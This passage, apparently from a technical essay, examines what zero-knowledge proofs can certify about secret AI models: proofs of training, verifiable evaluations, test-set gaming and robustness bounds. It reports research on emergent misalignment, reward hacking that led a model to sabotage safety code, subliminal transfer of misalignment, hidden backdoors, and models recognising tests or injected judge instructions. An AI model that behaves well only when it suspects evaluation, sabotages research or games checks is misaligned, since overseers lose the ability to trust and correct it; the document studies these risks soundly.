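| No limit on text length, numbers of fixed size | Yes | At least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME |

The last row is relevant to zkML because quantized networks use numbers of fixed size. NEXPTIME, a class of problems whose witnesses may take exponentially long to check, is known to contain problems that no fast algorithm can solve, so this negative result doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. Sälzer and colleagues rule out only a fully automatic method that never errs and always finds a proof when the claim is true. Methods that sometimes stop without an answer remain possible, and people use these in practice.

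### Proofs that cover every case

When a solver reports that no bad input exists, a sceptic has to trust the program or run it again. Katz and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in their tool, which relied on rounded arithmetic, and proposed future work on proofs that a separate program could check. Such a proof records the steps that led to the solver's result, as well as the result itself.

Here is a small example. A network takes one number x between −2 and 4, and its output is ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x). The claim is that the output never exceeds 3. Each neuron can reach 3, so bounding them separately gives only 3 + 3 = 6, which is too weak. Splitting into cases works:

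- If x is at least 1, the second neuron returns 0, and the output is x − 1, which is at most 3.
- If x is at most 1, the first neuron returns 0, and the output is 1 − x, which is also at most 3.

Two cases cover infinitely many inputs. For a larger network, the record is a tree of cases with simple arithmetic at the end of each branch. A checker confirms that the cases leave no gaps and that the arithmetic is right. The check doesn't depend on how the solver found the tree.

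A proof in formal logic is also a series of steps that are each quick to check. For example, from "A or B" and "not A, or B", a reader can derive B, whether A is true or false. If a chain of such steps ends in a contradiction, the starting conditions have no solution.

Checking a tree of cases or a chain of deductions is an ordinary computation, so the theorem for NP applies to it. The prover adds the argument to the witness, along with the weights, and proves in zero knowledge that the argument is valid for the committed weights. The verifier learns that a correct argument exists, and usually some limit on its length, but doesn't see the individual cases. This turns the universal claim "no input does X" into the existential claim "there is a valid argument that no input does X", which is the kind of claim that proof systems can handle.

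However, the argument can be very long. Each ReLU neuron either passes its input on or returns zero, so 300 neurons allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. In practice, the solver rules out most branches before fixing the state of every neuron. For the 41 networks that Katz and colleagues verified on the property about distant aircraft, it split into cases about 1.5 million times, an average of about 37,000 per network. A proof system could plausibly handle an argument of that size, but there is no guarantee that the number of splits will stay manageable as networks grow.

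Cruder bounds that need no splitting can shorten the argument. Zhong and colleagues use them in their system for certifying small regions of inputs. The prover searches for good bounds outside the proof and checks only the result inside it. Cruder bounds will fail to prove some true claims, just as the separate bounds on the two neurons failed to prove the limit of 3.

The same compromise comes up in the construction of proof systems. In *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set out to speed up zkML by deleting redundant checks. A zero-knowledge proof shows that some witness passes all the checks. A check is safe to delete only if every witness that passes the others would pass it too, and they note that determining this is intractable in general, even for a single check. Their tool searches for a derivation of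 the check from the others and keeps the check if it finds none. It may therefore keep some redundant checks, but it still removed a quarter of the checks on average.

Certificates are also much easier to find when the designer has planned for them. For example, if the last step of a language model always gives one particular token a probability of zero, one line is enough to prove that the model never outputs that token on any of the 10⁵⁴²⁸ prompts. The same method can't prove that a model never helps anyone build a weapon, because blocking a single token wouldn't prevent such help.

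### Agents and Rice's theorem

By Rice's theorem, a classic result about computation, no algorithm can take any program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. The theorem does not rule out proving interesting things about particular programs, though people sometimes read it that way. Much of the difficulty comes from programs that may run forever.

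A network with fixed weights, whole-number arithmetic and a maximum input length has a finite number of possible inputs and always stops after a known number of steps. Trying every input therefore decides any behavioural property that a computer can check on each output. This is far too slow in practice, but a clever certificate may avoid the need for it.

The theorem's limits apply again when the model becomes part of an agent that can run code and has unlimited memory. Suppose the agent's task is to run some program and delete a file once the program finishes. Whether the agent will ever delete the file then depends on whether the program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. The network has the same weights and each run is still finite, but there is no limit on the number of runs or on how much information the agent carries from one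 to the next.

Real agents run on finite machines and usually have a time limit, so "the agent doesn't delete the file within 10,000 steps" is decidable in principle. But a proof would have to cover everything the agent's tools might return during those steps, including web pages and messages from strangers. Someone would first have to describe all these possibilities formally, and their number grows with every step.

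As with ReLU networks, some cases are easy to prove despite a general impossibility result. If the code around the model gives it no way to make payments, a short check of that code can show that the agent will never make one, whatever its weights. The same proof would succeed for a model that would steal from its user's bank account if it could.

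## Does a proof of training show what the model learned to pursue?

A proof of training certifies a historical claim, that committed weights result from a stated training procedure run on committed data. Of all the statements that researchers can currently prove about hidden weights, this comes closest to the word "objective", because the stated procedure includes the loss or reward function. The full claim looks like this:

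> The prover knows starting weights, training data and final weights that match three public commitments. Running the named algorithm on that data from those starting weights, with the named loss function, settings and random seed, produces those final weights.

The seed is the number the program uses to generate its random choices, such as the order in which it reads the data. Together, these ingredients determine the final weights. The proof hides the weights and the data but usually not the training procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the public checking program encodes this procedure, which many companies treat as a trade secret.

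### One proved training step

Suppose the training data for the earlier one-neuron network, with weights (3, −2), contains the input (2, 1) with the target output 9. The loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is 1/5. One step of gradient descent goes as follows.

1. The neuron computes 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4, and ReLU leaves the 4 unchanged.
2. The error is 4 − 9 = −5.
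3. The error passes back through ReLU. It stays at −5 because the sum was positive. A negative sum would have turned it into 0.
4. Multiplying the error by the two inputs gives the gradient, (−10, −5).
5. Subtracting one fifth of the gradient from the weights gives (5, −1).

The new weights return exactly 9. (Real training averages the gradient over a batch of examples and takes much smaller steps.)

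As in a proof of inference, ReLU is the awkward part, and training uses it twice, once in each direction. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, deal with both uses together. For each neuron, the prover commits to the absolute value a of the sum and to a bit b, which is 1 if the sum is positive and 0 if it is negative. Write z for the sum, y for the output after ReLU, and g_y and g_z for the error before and after it passes back through ReLU. The verifier picks a random r, and the prover shows that

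z + a + r·y + r²·g_z = ((2 + r)·a + r²·g_y)·b.

In the example, z, a and y are all 4, b is 1, and both errors are −5. With r = 10, both sides equal −452. If the prover falsely reported g_z as −4, the left side would be −352. The prover must also show that b is 0 or 1, that a isn't negative, and that it rounded correctly when the division by 5 leaves a remainder.

The next step then starts from the commitment to (5, −1), so the steps form a chain. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the proof fails if the trainer uses an example outside the approved data, skips or reorders an update, or changes a setting such as the learning rate.

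### What existing systems prove

The table shows four systems and the part of a model's history that each leaves open.

| System | What it proves | Largest model reported | Proving time | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | Training updates on committed data | 10 million weights | Under 1 second per update | Whether the data was acceptable |
| Kaizen | A chain of updates of any length | 10 million weights | 15 minutes per update | Whether the data was acceptable |
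| zkLoRA | Updates to a small add-on to a language model | 13 billion weights | About 2 to 4 minutes per update | How the underlying model was trained |
| zkLLMPoT | The loss of a finished model on chosen texts | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds per 512-token text | Every training step |

The first two times aren't directly comparable. Sun and colleagues gain speed by stacking similar operations from different layers and updates and proving them together on a graphics chip. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system built for an image-recognition network. Kaizen does the extra work of folding each new proof into the earlier ones, so the verifier gets a single 1.63-megabyte file and can check it in 130 milliseconds, however long the run was. But at 15 minutes per update, proving 10,000 updates would take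 about 104 days.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends proofs of training to much larger models by proving low-rank adaptation, a kind of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. According to Xia and colleagues, each proof takes about a thousand times as long as the update itself. The proof covers only the change to the model, so it would be just as valid if the original model already had a harmful tendency.

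In *zkLLMPoT*, the trainer proves a finished model's loss on texts chosen by an auditor. This does not prove the whole training run or even a sample of its steps, although the method's name includes "proof of training". The trainer must commit to the model before the auditor chooses the texts, so the trainer can't adapt the model to them. But a model trained on entirely different data would also pass if it reached the same loss. The reported times are sums of separate benchmarks for individual operations on synthetic numbers, not timings of a complete proof. The paper warns against reading such a certificate as a guarantee of a model's safety or origins.

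### A proposal for the largest models

No existing system comes close to proving the full training of a frontier language model. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to check pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Nobody has built the system, and the researchers estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about three years away.

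They would avoid most of the cost by proving a random sample of the work:

1. Before training, the company commits to its training program, its data and its starting weights. The auditor commits to a secret random seed.
2. During training, the company's machines publish short fingerprints of their intermediate results at every step, and separate devices record fingerprints of the traffic between machines.
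3. Once this record is frozen, the auditor reveals the seed, which selects the steps to check.
4. The company reruns those steps and proves that randomly chosen numbers from them agree with the fingerprints.

The proof would cover the floating-point arithmetic that the chips perform. Earlier systems prove an integer version of training, which is a different computation.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the overhead for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B at about 2–10% of the training cost, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. Most of it comes from making the chips give exactly the same result whenever a step is rerun. They measured that part at 1.6–8.2%, but on a model with 7 billion weights, using eight chips. Most of the other costs are estimates. Proving one full step would take 1,024 chips about seven hours, so their example budget for a 100,000-step run includes only ten full-step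 proofs, alongside thousands of smaller checks.

Sampling is good at catching widespread cheating. If 1% of the steps are false, a random sample of 1,000 steps misses all of them about once in 23,000 attempts. If only one step in 100,000 is false, a sample of that size finds it 1% of the time. The authors acknowledge this limit. They also say their riskiest assumption is that someone can prove the backward pass in floating-point arithmetic at all, even for a model with a million weights. A fundamental obstacle there, they say, would force them to redesign the protocol.

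### Certifying the reward

The proposal doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, which developers commonly use after pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a reward function scores them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. A proof of this stage could provide the most evidence about what a developer was training the model to do.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues sketch how an extension might work. If the reward is ordinary code, such as a check that a program passes its tests, the developer would commit to it as part of the training procedure. The proof would also have to cover the model's answers, because they become its training data. With a committed random seed, the prover could recompute each answer and show that the model produced it at that stage of training.

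Often the reward comes instead from a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, usually after training on human judgements. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proves that a committed reward model gave a stated score. For models with 1 to 8 billion weights, each proof took 50 to 206 seconds. Even at 50 seconds, one prover would need about 58 days to certify 100,000 scores. The proof also starts after the text has been turned into numbers inside the network, so it doesn't establish that those numbers represent the right text. The paper explicitly does not claim to show that the reward model is well trained, unbiased or aligned.

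If proofs of training come to require less computation, a verifier could learn exactly which reward function shaped a model. If that function's code were public, outsiders could read it and look for loopholes, which would be an improvement on a company's assurance that it trained its model to be honest. But the proof would not show whether the model learned to pursue what the code rewards.

### One reward, two goals

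The standard demonstration of goal misgeneralisation uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play it, with a reward for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, so it had not lost the ability to play.

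A reward for reaching the right-hand end would have given the same scores in every training level and, with the same seed, the same final weights. The developer could therefore truthfully prove both of these statements:

- Training with a reward for reaching the coin produces these weights.
- Training with a reward for reaching the right-hand end produces these weights.

Both proofs would be sound. Neither would tell a verifier what the agent will do when the coin is somewhere else.

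The recipe determines the weights, and the weights determine how the agent behaves in every level, so a proof of the recipe settles the behaviour in principle. But that doesn't help anyone who can't work out the behaviour from the recipe. Someone with the code, the levels and the seed could repeat the training and would still have to move the coin to see what the agent did.

A proof about the training data could help. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in as few as 2% of training levels made the agent considerably better at finding it. A developer could prove that its committed levels met that condition, but someone would first have to realize that the coin's position might confuse the agent. A language model's training data has far more features that happen to accompany good answers, too many for anyone to list.

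The random seed can also affect which rules a model learns, even when the data and loss function stay the same. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data, changing only the random choices. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test examples, the models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On examples that swapped subject and object, such as whether "the lawyer saw the actor" implies "the actor saw the lawyer", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

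### Harmful behaviour from harmless-looking training

The CoinRun agent learned a goal that is easy to see in the training levels once someone points it out, but experiments on language models have produced stranger results.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws, without mentioning the flaws. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Some answers said that AIs should enslave humans. In a version published in *Nature* in 2026, the team reported rates of up to 50% in newer models.

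In their control experiment, they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. A proof could have certified that both datasets contained no hostile statements about humans, but not that either was free of insecure code, so neither property distinguishes them. To distinguish them, a predicate would have to capture what the code implies about the assistant's intentions, and the researchers had to train the models to learn that this mattered.

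Reinforcement learning can also produce behavior that was not directly rewarded. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to make tests appear to pass without solving the problem. It also began to misbehave in other settings. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

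The researchers then repeated the training with a prompt telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but most of its misbehaviour elsewhere disappeared. The scoring code was the same in both runs, and both models learned to exploit it. So a proof that a model was trained with that code would hold for both the model that sabotaged research and the one that mostly didn't. A complete record of the training would include the prompt, but a verifier would need this experiment, or one like it, to know why the prompt was important.

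Inspecting the data can reveal even less about what the model learned. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Lists written by a misaligned model also passed on misalignment, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

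The one-neuron network shows how this can happen. Suppose that a teacher began with the weights (3, −2) and changed to (4, −1), while a student still has (3, −2). Training the student to copy the teacher's output on the single input (2, 1) goes as follows:

- On (2, 1), the teacher returns 7 and the student returns 4, so the student's error is −3.
- With a learning rate of 1/5, the student's weights become (4.2, −1.4).
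- On (5, 4), which was not in the training data, the student's output rises from 7 to 15.4. The teacher's output there is 16.

Copying one answer moved the student's weights towards the teacher's, so the student also picked up the teacher's behaviour on other inputs. Cloud and colleagues prove more generally that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, does not move the student away from the teacher. In their experiments, the transfer mostly failed when teacher and student came from different base models.

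No filter on the content of the lists could reliably rule this out, so a proof that every list passed a filter wouldn't either. A proof about where the data came from might rule it out. A developer could commit to the teacher, prove that it produced the data, and prove that the teacher came from a different base model. That would take a great deal of computation, and it wouldn't work for text collected from the internet, which has no such record of how it was produced.

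### What a proof of training can rule out

A proof of training is better at ruling out particular causes of harmful behaviour than at showing that the behaviour is absent. If a regulator suspects that certain documents make models dangerous, a developer could prove that its committed data contains none of them. The developer could also prove that every example came from an approved source. These checks are exact and don't depend on any theory of a model's objectives, though rewording specific documents can evade a ban on them.

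Statistical checks take less computation but are much weaker. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest using a random sample to prove that the share of training data flagged by a public classifier stays below a limit. Suppose someone adds 6,000 harmful documents, the number that Betley and colleagues used, to a dataset of a billion. They would make up 0.0006% of the data, and a random sample of 100,000 documents would contain none of them about 55% of the time. Whether 6,000 examples would have the same effect when mixed into so much other text is uncertain, but a low share of flagged documents doesn't rule that effect out.

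A company that chooses its own random seed can train 100 versions of a model, keep the one that generalises in the way it prefers, and truthfully prove how it trained that one. To prevent this, the seed could come from a public lottery held after the company has committed to its data and code. The company could still abandon the result and start again, so a regulator would also need a record of every commitment. Even without deliberate selection, the model may still generalise badly by chance.

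A complete chain of proofs, from the starting weights to the final ones, would also rule out undeclared fine-tuning before the final commitment. Checking only a random sample of steps gives weaker assurance. At 64 examples per step, secret fine-tuning on 6,000 examples takes 94 steps. If a company hid these in a run of 100,000 and the auditor checked 1,000 at random, the auditor would miss all of them about 39% of the time. Larger violations are easier to find. If a company trained on ten times as much data as it had declared, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that checking two random inputs against the declared dataset would expose it 99% of the time.

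Even a complete chain shows only what happened after its first commitment. The starting weights are supposed to be random numbers, but a company could commit to a model it had already trained, perhaps one with a hidden backdoor, and then prove every later step honestly. To rule this out, the company would have to show that it generated the starting weights from a public random seed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list this check as a possible upgrade to their protocol, but the basic version doesn't include it.

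## What does a proven test result show about untested behaviour?

Since a proof of training doesn't settle how the finished model behaves, a regulator might prefer to test it. Developers already publish test results, but when the weights are secret, outsiders have to take the results on trust. A verifiable evaluation combines many proofs of inference into a claim about a score:

> The prover knows weights that match the commitment c. The model with those weights gave an acceptable output on at least 9,900 of these 10,000 test inputs.

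It has four steps.

1. The developer commits to the weights.
2. The parties fix the test inputs and the rule for scoring an output.
3. The developer runs the model on each input and proves that the committed weights produced the output.
4. The developer proves that the scoring rule, applied to those outputs, gives the stated score.

If the proofs verify, the score is correct for the inputs on the list. Any conclusion about other inputs is a statistical inference that depends on how the test inputs were chosen.

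### Early demonstrations

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a version that accepts almost any kind of model. They tried it on eight small ones. These included classifiers for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, half of an image generator trained on the CelebA collection of faces, and a language model with 250,000 weights, which they ran on a sample of programming problems. Proving one output took 0.3 seconds for the simplest digit classifier and 46 minutes for the language model, where an output is a single token. At that speed, one machine would need about 322 days to prove 10,000 one-token answers. (Later systems are much faster.)

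The developer also has to decide how much to publish. If it releases every output with its proof, anyone can recompute the score and look for other problems. South and colleagues mention facial recognition, where a good overall score can hide much better performance on white and male faces than on others. But a competitor could use the outputs to train a copy of the model. The developer can instead use a further proof to reveal only the score, which protects against this copying but prevents anyone else from looking for those other problems.

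Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, went further with a system called ZkAudit. The developer first makes a proof of training. A user can then propose any function of the data and weights, and the developer computes it and proves the result. One of their audits asks whether a film recommender is suppressing a particular film. It compares the film's ranking with those of randomly chosen others:

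| Target precision | Films sampled | Actual error | Cost of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 percentage points | 600 | 1.1 points | $0.42 |
| Within 1 percentage point | 14,979 | 0.1 points | $10.59 |

Five times the precision takes about 25 times as many samples. This works because the audit samples at random from the full set that the claim is about. ZkAudit doesn't protect against a developer who manipulates the training data, which is a serious gap.

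### Passing the test without having the property

Suppose an insurer uses a secret model to approve or deny claims, and a regulator requires the model to be 95% accurate. The insurer would save money by denying nearly everything. If the insurer committed to the model's weights at the audit and attached a proof of inference to every later decision, it couldn't pass the audit with one model and deploy another. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) shows that the insurer can still cheat if it sees the test claims before it commits.

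A simplified version of their attack uses a model whose only input is the claim amount, in whole dollars. The test consists of three valid claims, for $400, $900 and $1,500. The insurer trains a decision tree on those three amounts, marked "approve", and on the amounts one dollar above and below each of them, marked "deny". The resulting tree approves exactly the three test amounts and denies everything else. It scores 100% on the test, and since the insurer did train it correctly, the insurer could prove that too.

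In experiments by Luck and colleagues on public datasets, an attacker could certify a model as more than 99% accurate when it scored below 30% on fresh examples from the same source. Most of these experiments used decision trees, and the results for neural networks are preliminary. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and test data didn't reliably expose the attack. They also examined nine earlier certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, often because the schemes allow public test sets or don't specify when the developer sees the tests.

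The cryptography in these schemes works as intended, but it certifies the wrong property. Write h for the model and S for the test set. The earlier schemes prove that h has a low error rate on S. An auditor wants to know ℓ(h), the probability that h is wrong on a fresh example drawn from D, the distribution of cases that the model will meet in use. Luck and colleagues therefore define a secure certification as one where a model that passes has the desired property on D, up to a small stated margin. Their protocol changes the order of events:

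1. The developer commits to h.
2. The auditor draws n random tests from D and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer proves that the committed model's error rate on those tests is at most t + δ, where t is the error rate the auditor wants and δ is a margin for sampling error.

A model whose true error rate exceeds t + 2δ then passes with probability at most 2e^(−2nδ²). With 10,000 tests, t = 5% and δ = 2%, a model that is wrong more than 9% of the time passes at most about once in 1,500 attempts. In the insurance example, designing the tree around three particular amounts would not help it pass, because the auditor would choose new amounts after the tree was fixed.

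*zkLLMPoT*, described earlier, uses the same order. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) tries to certify that a model generalises, rather than that it reached a score. But it assumes that the developer can't choose or forge the committed data, and the insurer's attack violates that assumption.

### Who picks the tests, and who marks them?

A developer that chose its own tests could leave out the ones its model fails, so an auditor or a public lottery has to choose them. Either way, the developer must eventually see the tests to run the model on them. Luck and colleagues think an audit is unlikely to stay secure if it reuses tests the developer has already seen, so an auditor needs a steady supply of new ones.

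South and colleagues suggest that a regulator could keep a test set off the internet and publish only a commitment to it. This would let outsiders confirm that two models were tested on the same questions. They would still have to take the regulator's word that the questions were good.

Marking is easy when the answer is a digit or a letter. It is harder to decide whether a long reply would help someone build a weapon, so developers often use another language model as a judge. If the replies and the judge's weights are both public, anyone can rerun the judge. If the developer keeps the replies secret, the proof must also cover the judge's computation, with a separate commitment for the judge, because otherwise the developer could make up the verdicts.

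This adds a second large network to the computation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) considers a similar problem for an AI system that assesses funding proposals, and calls zero-knowledge proofs computationally prohibitive for language models with tens of billions of weights. It instead proposes running the model on secure hardware that attests to the computation.

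A proof that includes the judge shows that the judge marked the replies as harmless, so any mistakes the judge makes carry over to the certificate. If a judge misses one harmful reply in five at random and raises no false alarms, the true rate of harmful replies is 1.25 times the reported rate, and an auditor can correct for that. But if the judge misses one kind of harm altogether, perhaps in a language it handles poorly, running more tests will not reveal it.

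Drawing the tests after the commitment doesn't fix this, because the developer may know in advance which judge the auditor will use and can train its model to satisfy that judge. The replies are also the judge's input, so a reply could contain text that sways the verdict. The grant-evaluation proposal faces the same risk, because applicants might plant instructions in their applications.

### What 10,000 clean tests allow

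Suppose the judge is perfect and the auditor draws the tests properly. A model that fails on a share q of all inputs will pass all n independent random tests with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For 10,000 tests and q = 0.0003, this is about 5%. A model with a higher failure rate is less likely to pass, so 10,000 clean tests give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3 in 10,000 uses.

That would be an excellent result for a digit classifier, but a popular language model may answer a billion requests, and the same bound allows up to 300,000 failures among them. The true number could be zero, but the tests can't establish that. The bound is roughly 3/n after n clean tests, so lowering it to one failure in a billion would take about 3 billion clean tests, each with its own proof.

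The bound also assumes that the developer gets only one attempt. If it submits 20 models for audit and each fails on 3 uses in 10,000, the chance that at least one passes without a failure is about 64%. As with repeated training runs, the regulator needs a record of every commitment.

More fundamentally, the calculation requires the tests and the later uses to come from the same distribution. For insurance claims, an auditor can get close by sampling from last year's claims. Nobody has a comparable list of the conversations people will have with a chatbot. Users also change what they ask, and a user who finds a prompt that makes the model fail can send it a million times. Engineers face these problems with any product, but a model may also be able to distinguish a test from real use, and this problem matters most for claims about objectives.

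### When a model recognises a test

An image classifier that confuses two digits will do so whether or not anyone is testing it. But a model with a harmful goal might have a reason to behave well in tests, if failing would lead its developer to retrain or withdraw it. The model could then pass every test with the same score as a harmless model, and its developer could truthfully prove that score.

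Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness", and have measured it in several ways. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. They asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from, such as whether someone had a real need for the answer. Each model's score is how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models tested each scored higher than the same company's older models.

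These results broadly agree with the first large benchmark of this kind, which Needham and colleagues published in 2025. According to Li and colleagues, it used 1,000 transcripts and nine leading models, and the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts where the model worked as an agent. Li and colleagues also found a bias in such measurements. A real conversation looks real partly because of the style of the model in it, and this accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings. The exact scores are therefore less certain than the general finding that models do much better than chance.

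Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of some test runs. Models that don't write out their reasoning rarely mention being tested, but they may still be aware of it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with scores above 0.7.

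A model's recognition of a test puts a certificate at risk only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested whether models that control robots would carry out hazardous tasks. Where their reasoning was visible, models appeared to suspect a test in 19% of single-exchange episodes and 6% of episodes where they controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it seemed suspicious and 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they seemed suspicious.

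This looks like test-dependent behaviour, but the most obviously dangerous tasks might make the model both suspect a test and act more cautiously. *SayDo* reports that this suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation where the correct behaviour might be to refuse, and then followed the operator's instructions.

Experiments that directly alter a model's awareness of being evaluated provide better evidence about causes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several. In one from 2025, adding or removing reasoning about evaluation changed how often a model acted covertly. In another, from 2026, similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Researchers have also trained a model to add a particular kind of annotation to its code in tests but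 not in real use. A verifiable evaluation could have certified that this model adds those annotations, even though its users would have seen code without them.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness the researchers measured. Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave because it has noticed that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

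Tests are still useful if the model recognises only some of them. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it takes a conversation for real use, and it mistakes one test in ten for real use. Then 1,000 of 10,000 tests work as intended. If all of those are clean, and if they resemble real conversations in other respects, the model misbehaves in at most about 3 of every 1,000 conversations that it takes for real use. This bound is ten times weaker than it would be if the model recognised none of the tests. If the model recognises every test, the results give no bound.

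Scores like 0.89 suggest that current models mistake some tests for real use. But a model could hold back whenever it had the slightest suspicion that it was being tested. Only tests that aroused no suspicion at all would be informative about such a model, and an overall score doesn't show how many there are.

### Realistic tests and real use

One reply is to make tests more realistic. In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last answer and having the new model write a replacement. Li and colleagues tried this with six models, replacing up to nine messages at the end of each conversation. The style of the model that wrote the original answers still affected how test-like the conversation seemed. They recommend using real conversations from the same family of models, which limits the supply for a developer that hasn't released any models yet.

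The other reply is to stop relying on separate tests and check a random sample of real use. South and colleagues propose that a provider could answer requests immediately and prove some of the answers later, when a user or auditor challenges them. Combined with a record of every conversation, this could work as follows:

1. The provider commits to the model's weights and publishes a commitment to each conversation as it happens.
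2. At the end of the month, a public lottery selects 10,000 conversations.
3. The provider proves that the committed weights produced the replies in those conversations, and that a committed judge found no violation in them.

The sample now comes from the same uses that the claim covers. The model can't behave well only in the selected conversations, because nobody knows which ones they are until the month is over. The auditor needs to see only the number of violations, so the conversations can stay private. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) likewise prefers sampling for high-volume services and reserves full zero-knowledge audits for occasional on-demand checks.

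The same sample would probably expose a provider that often used a different model. South and colleagues note a small gap. A later proof shows that the committed model can produce a given reply, but another model may have produced it.

Checking real use has drawbacks that testing avoids. The auditor finds a violation only after it has happened, and a month without violations is evidence about the next month only if the requests and the model's opportunities to break the rules stay much the same. A model whose goal gave it a reason to wait would pass the checks until the right opportunity arose.

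A random sample also consists mostly of ordinary conversations. If one conversation in a million gives a model a real opportunity to do serious damage, a sample of 10,000 will contain no such conversation 99% of the time. To see how the model behaves in such a conversation, testers have to construct one, and the model may detect that it is a test.

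## Can a proof cover every input?

A certificate for a universal claim covers rare inputs as well as common ones. It comes from analysing the weights, so there is no test for the model to detect. No known method finds such certificates efficiently for every network, but researchers can find them for particular networks when the set of inputs is small.

They usually certify local robustness, which means that a classifier gives the same label to every input within a distance ε of a chosen one. For an image, this covers every version made by changing each pixel by at most ε.

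### Bounds from straight lines

Many current verification tools build on a method called CROWN, which *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced and applied to networks with more than 10,000 neurons. CROWN bounds each non-linear function in the network between two straight lines, one at or above it and the other at or below it. Lines are easy to add and substitute, so CROWN can carry the bounds through the whole network.

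Suppose a network reads one number x and chooses between two labels. It has two hidden neurons, and its output is the rival label's score minus the predicted label's score:

m = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(3x − 2) − 2.5

At x = 1, m is −2.5, so the predicted label wins. CROWN proves that it wins for every x from 0 to 2, as follows.

1. It finds the range of each neuron before ReLU. As x goes from 0 to 2, 2x − 1 goes from −1 to 3, and 3x − 2 goes from −2 to 4.
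2. The first ReLU has a plus sign in m, so it needs an upper bound. The straight line joining its values at the two ends of the range, 0 and 3, is 0.75(2x − 1) + 0.75, which simplifies to 1.5x.
3. The second ReLU has a minus sign, so it needs a lower bound. ReLU never returns less than its input, so 3x − 2 will do. (Zero is also a valid lower bound, but CROWN chooses it only when the range extends further below zero than above it.)
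4. Combining the lines gives m ≤ 1.5x − (3x − 2) − 2.5 = −1.5x − 0.5.
5. The right-hand side is largest at x = 0, where it equals −0.5.

So m is negative on the whole interval, and the label can't change. Bounding the two neurons separately would give an upper bound of 3 − 0 − 2.5 = 0.5, which doesn't rule out a positive m. CROWN gives a tighter bound because its lines account for both neurons depending on the same x.

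The bound is still loose, since the true maximum of m is about −2.17. If the constant were −1 instead of −2.5, the label would still never change, but CROWN's bound would be 1 and the proof would fail. Researchers call CROWN an incomplete verifier because, although any claim it proves is true, it can fail to prove a true claim.

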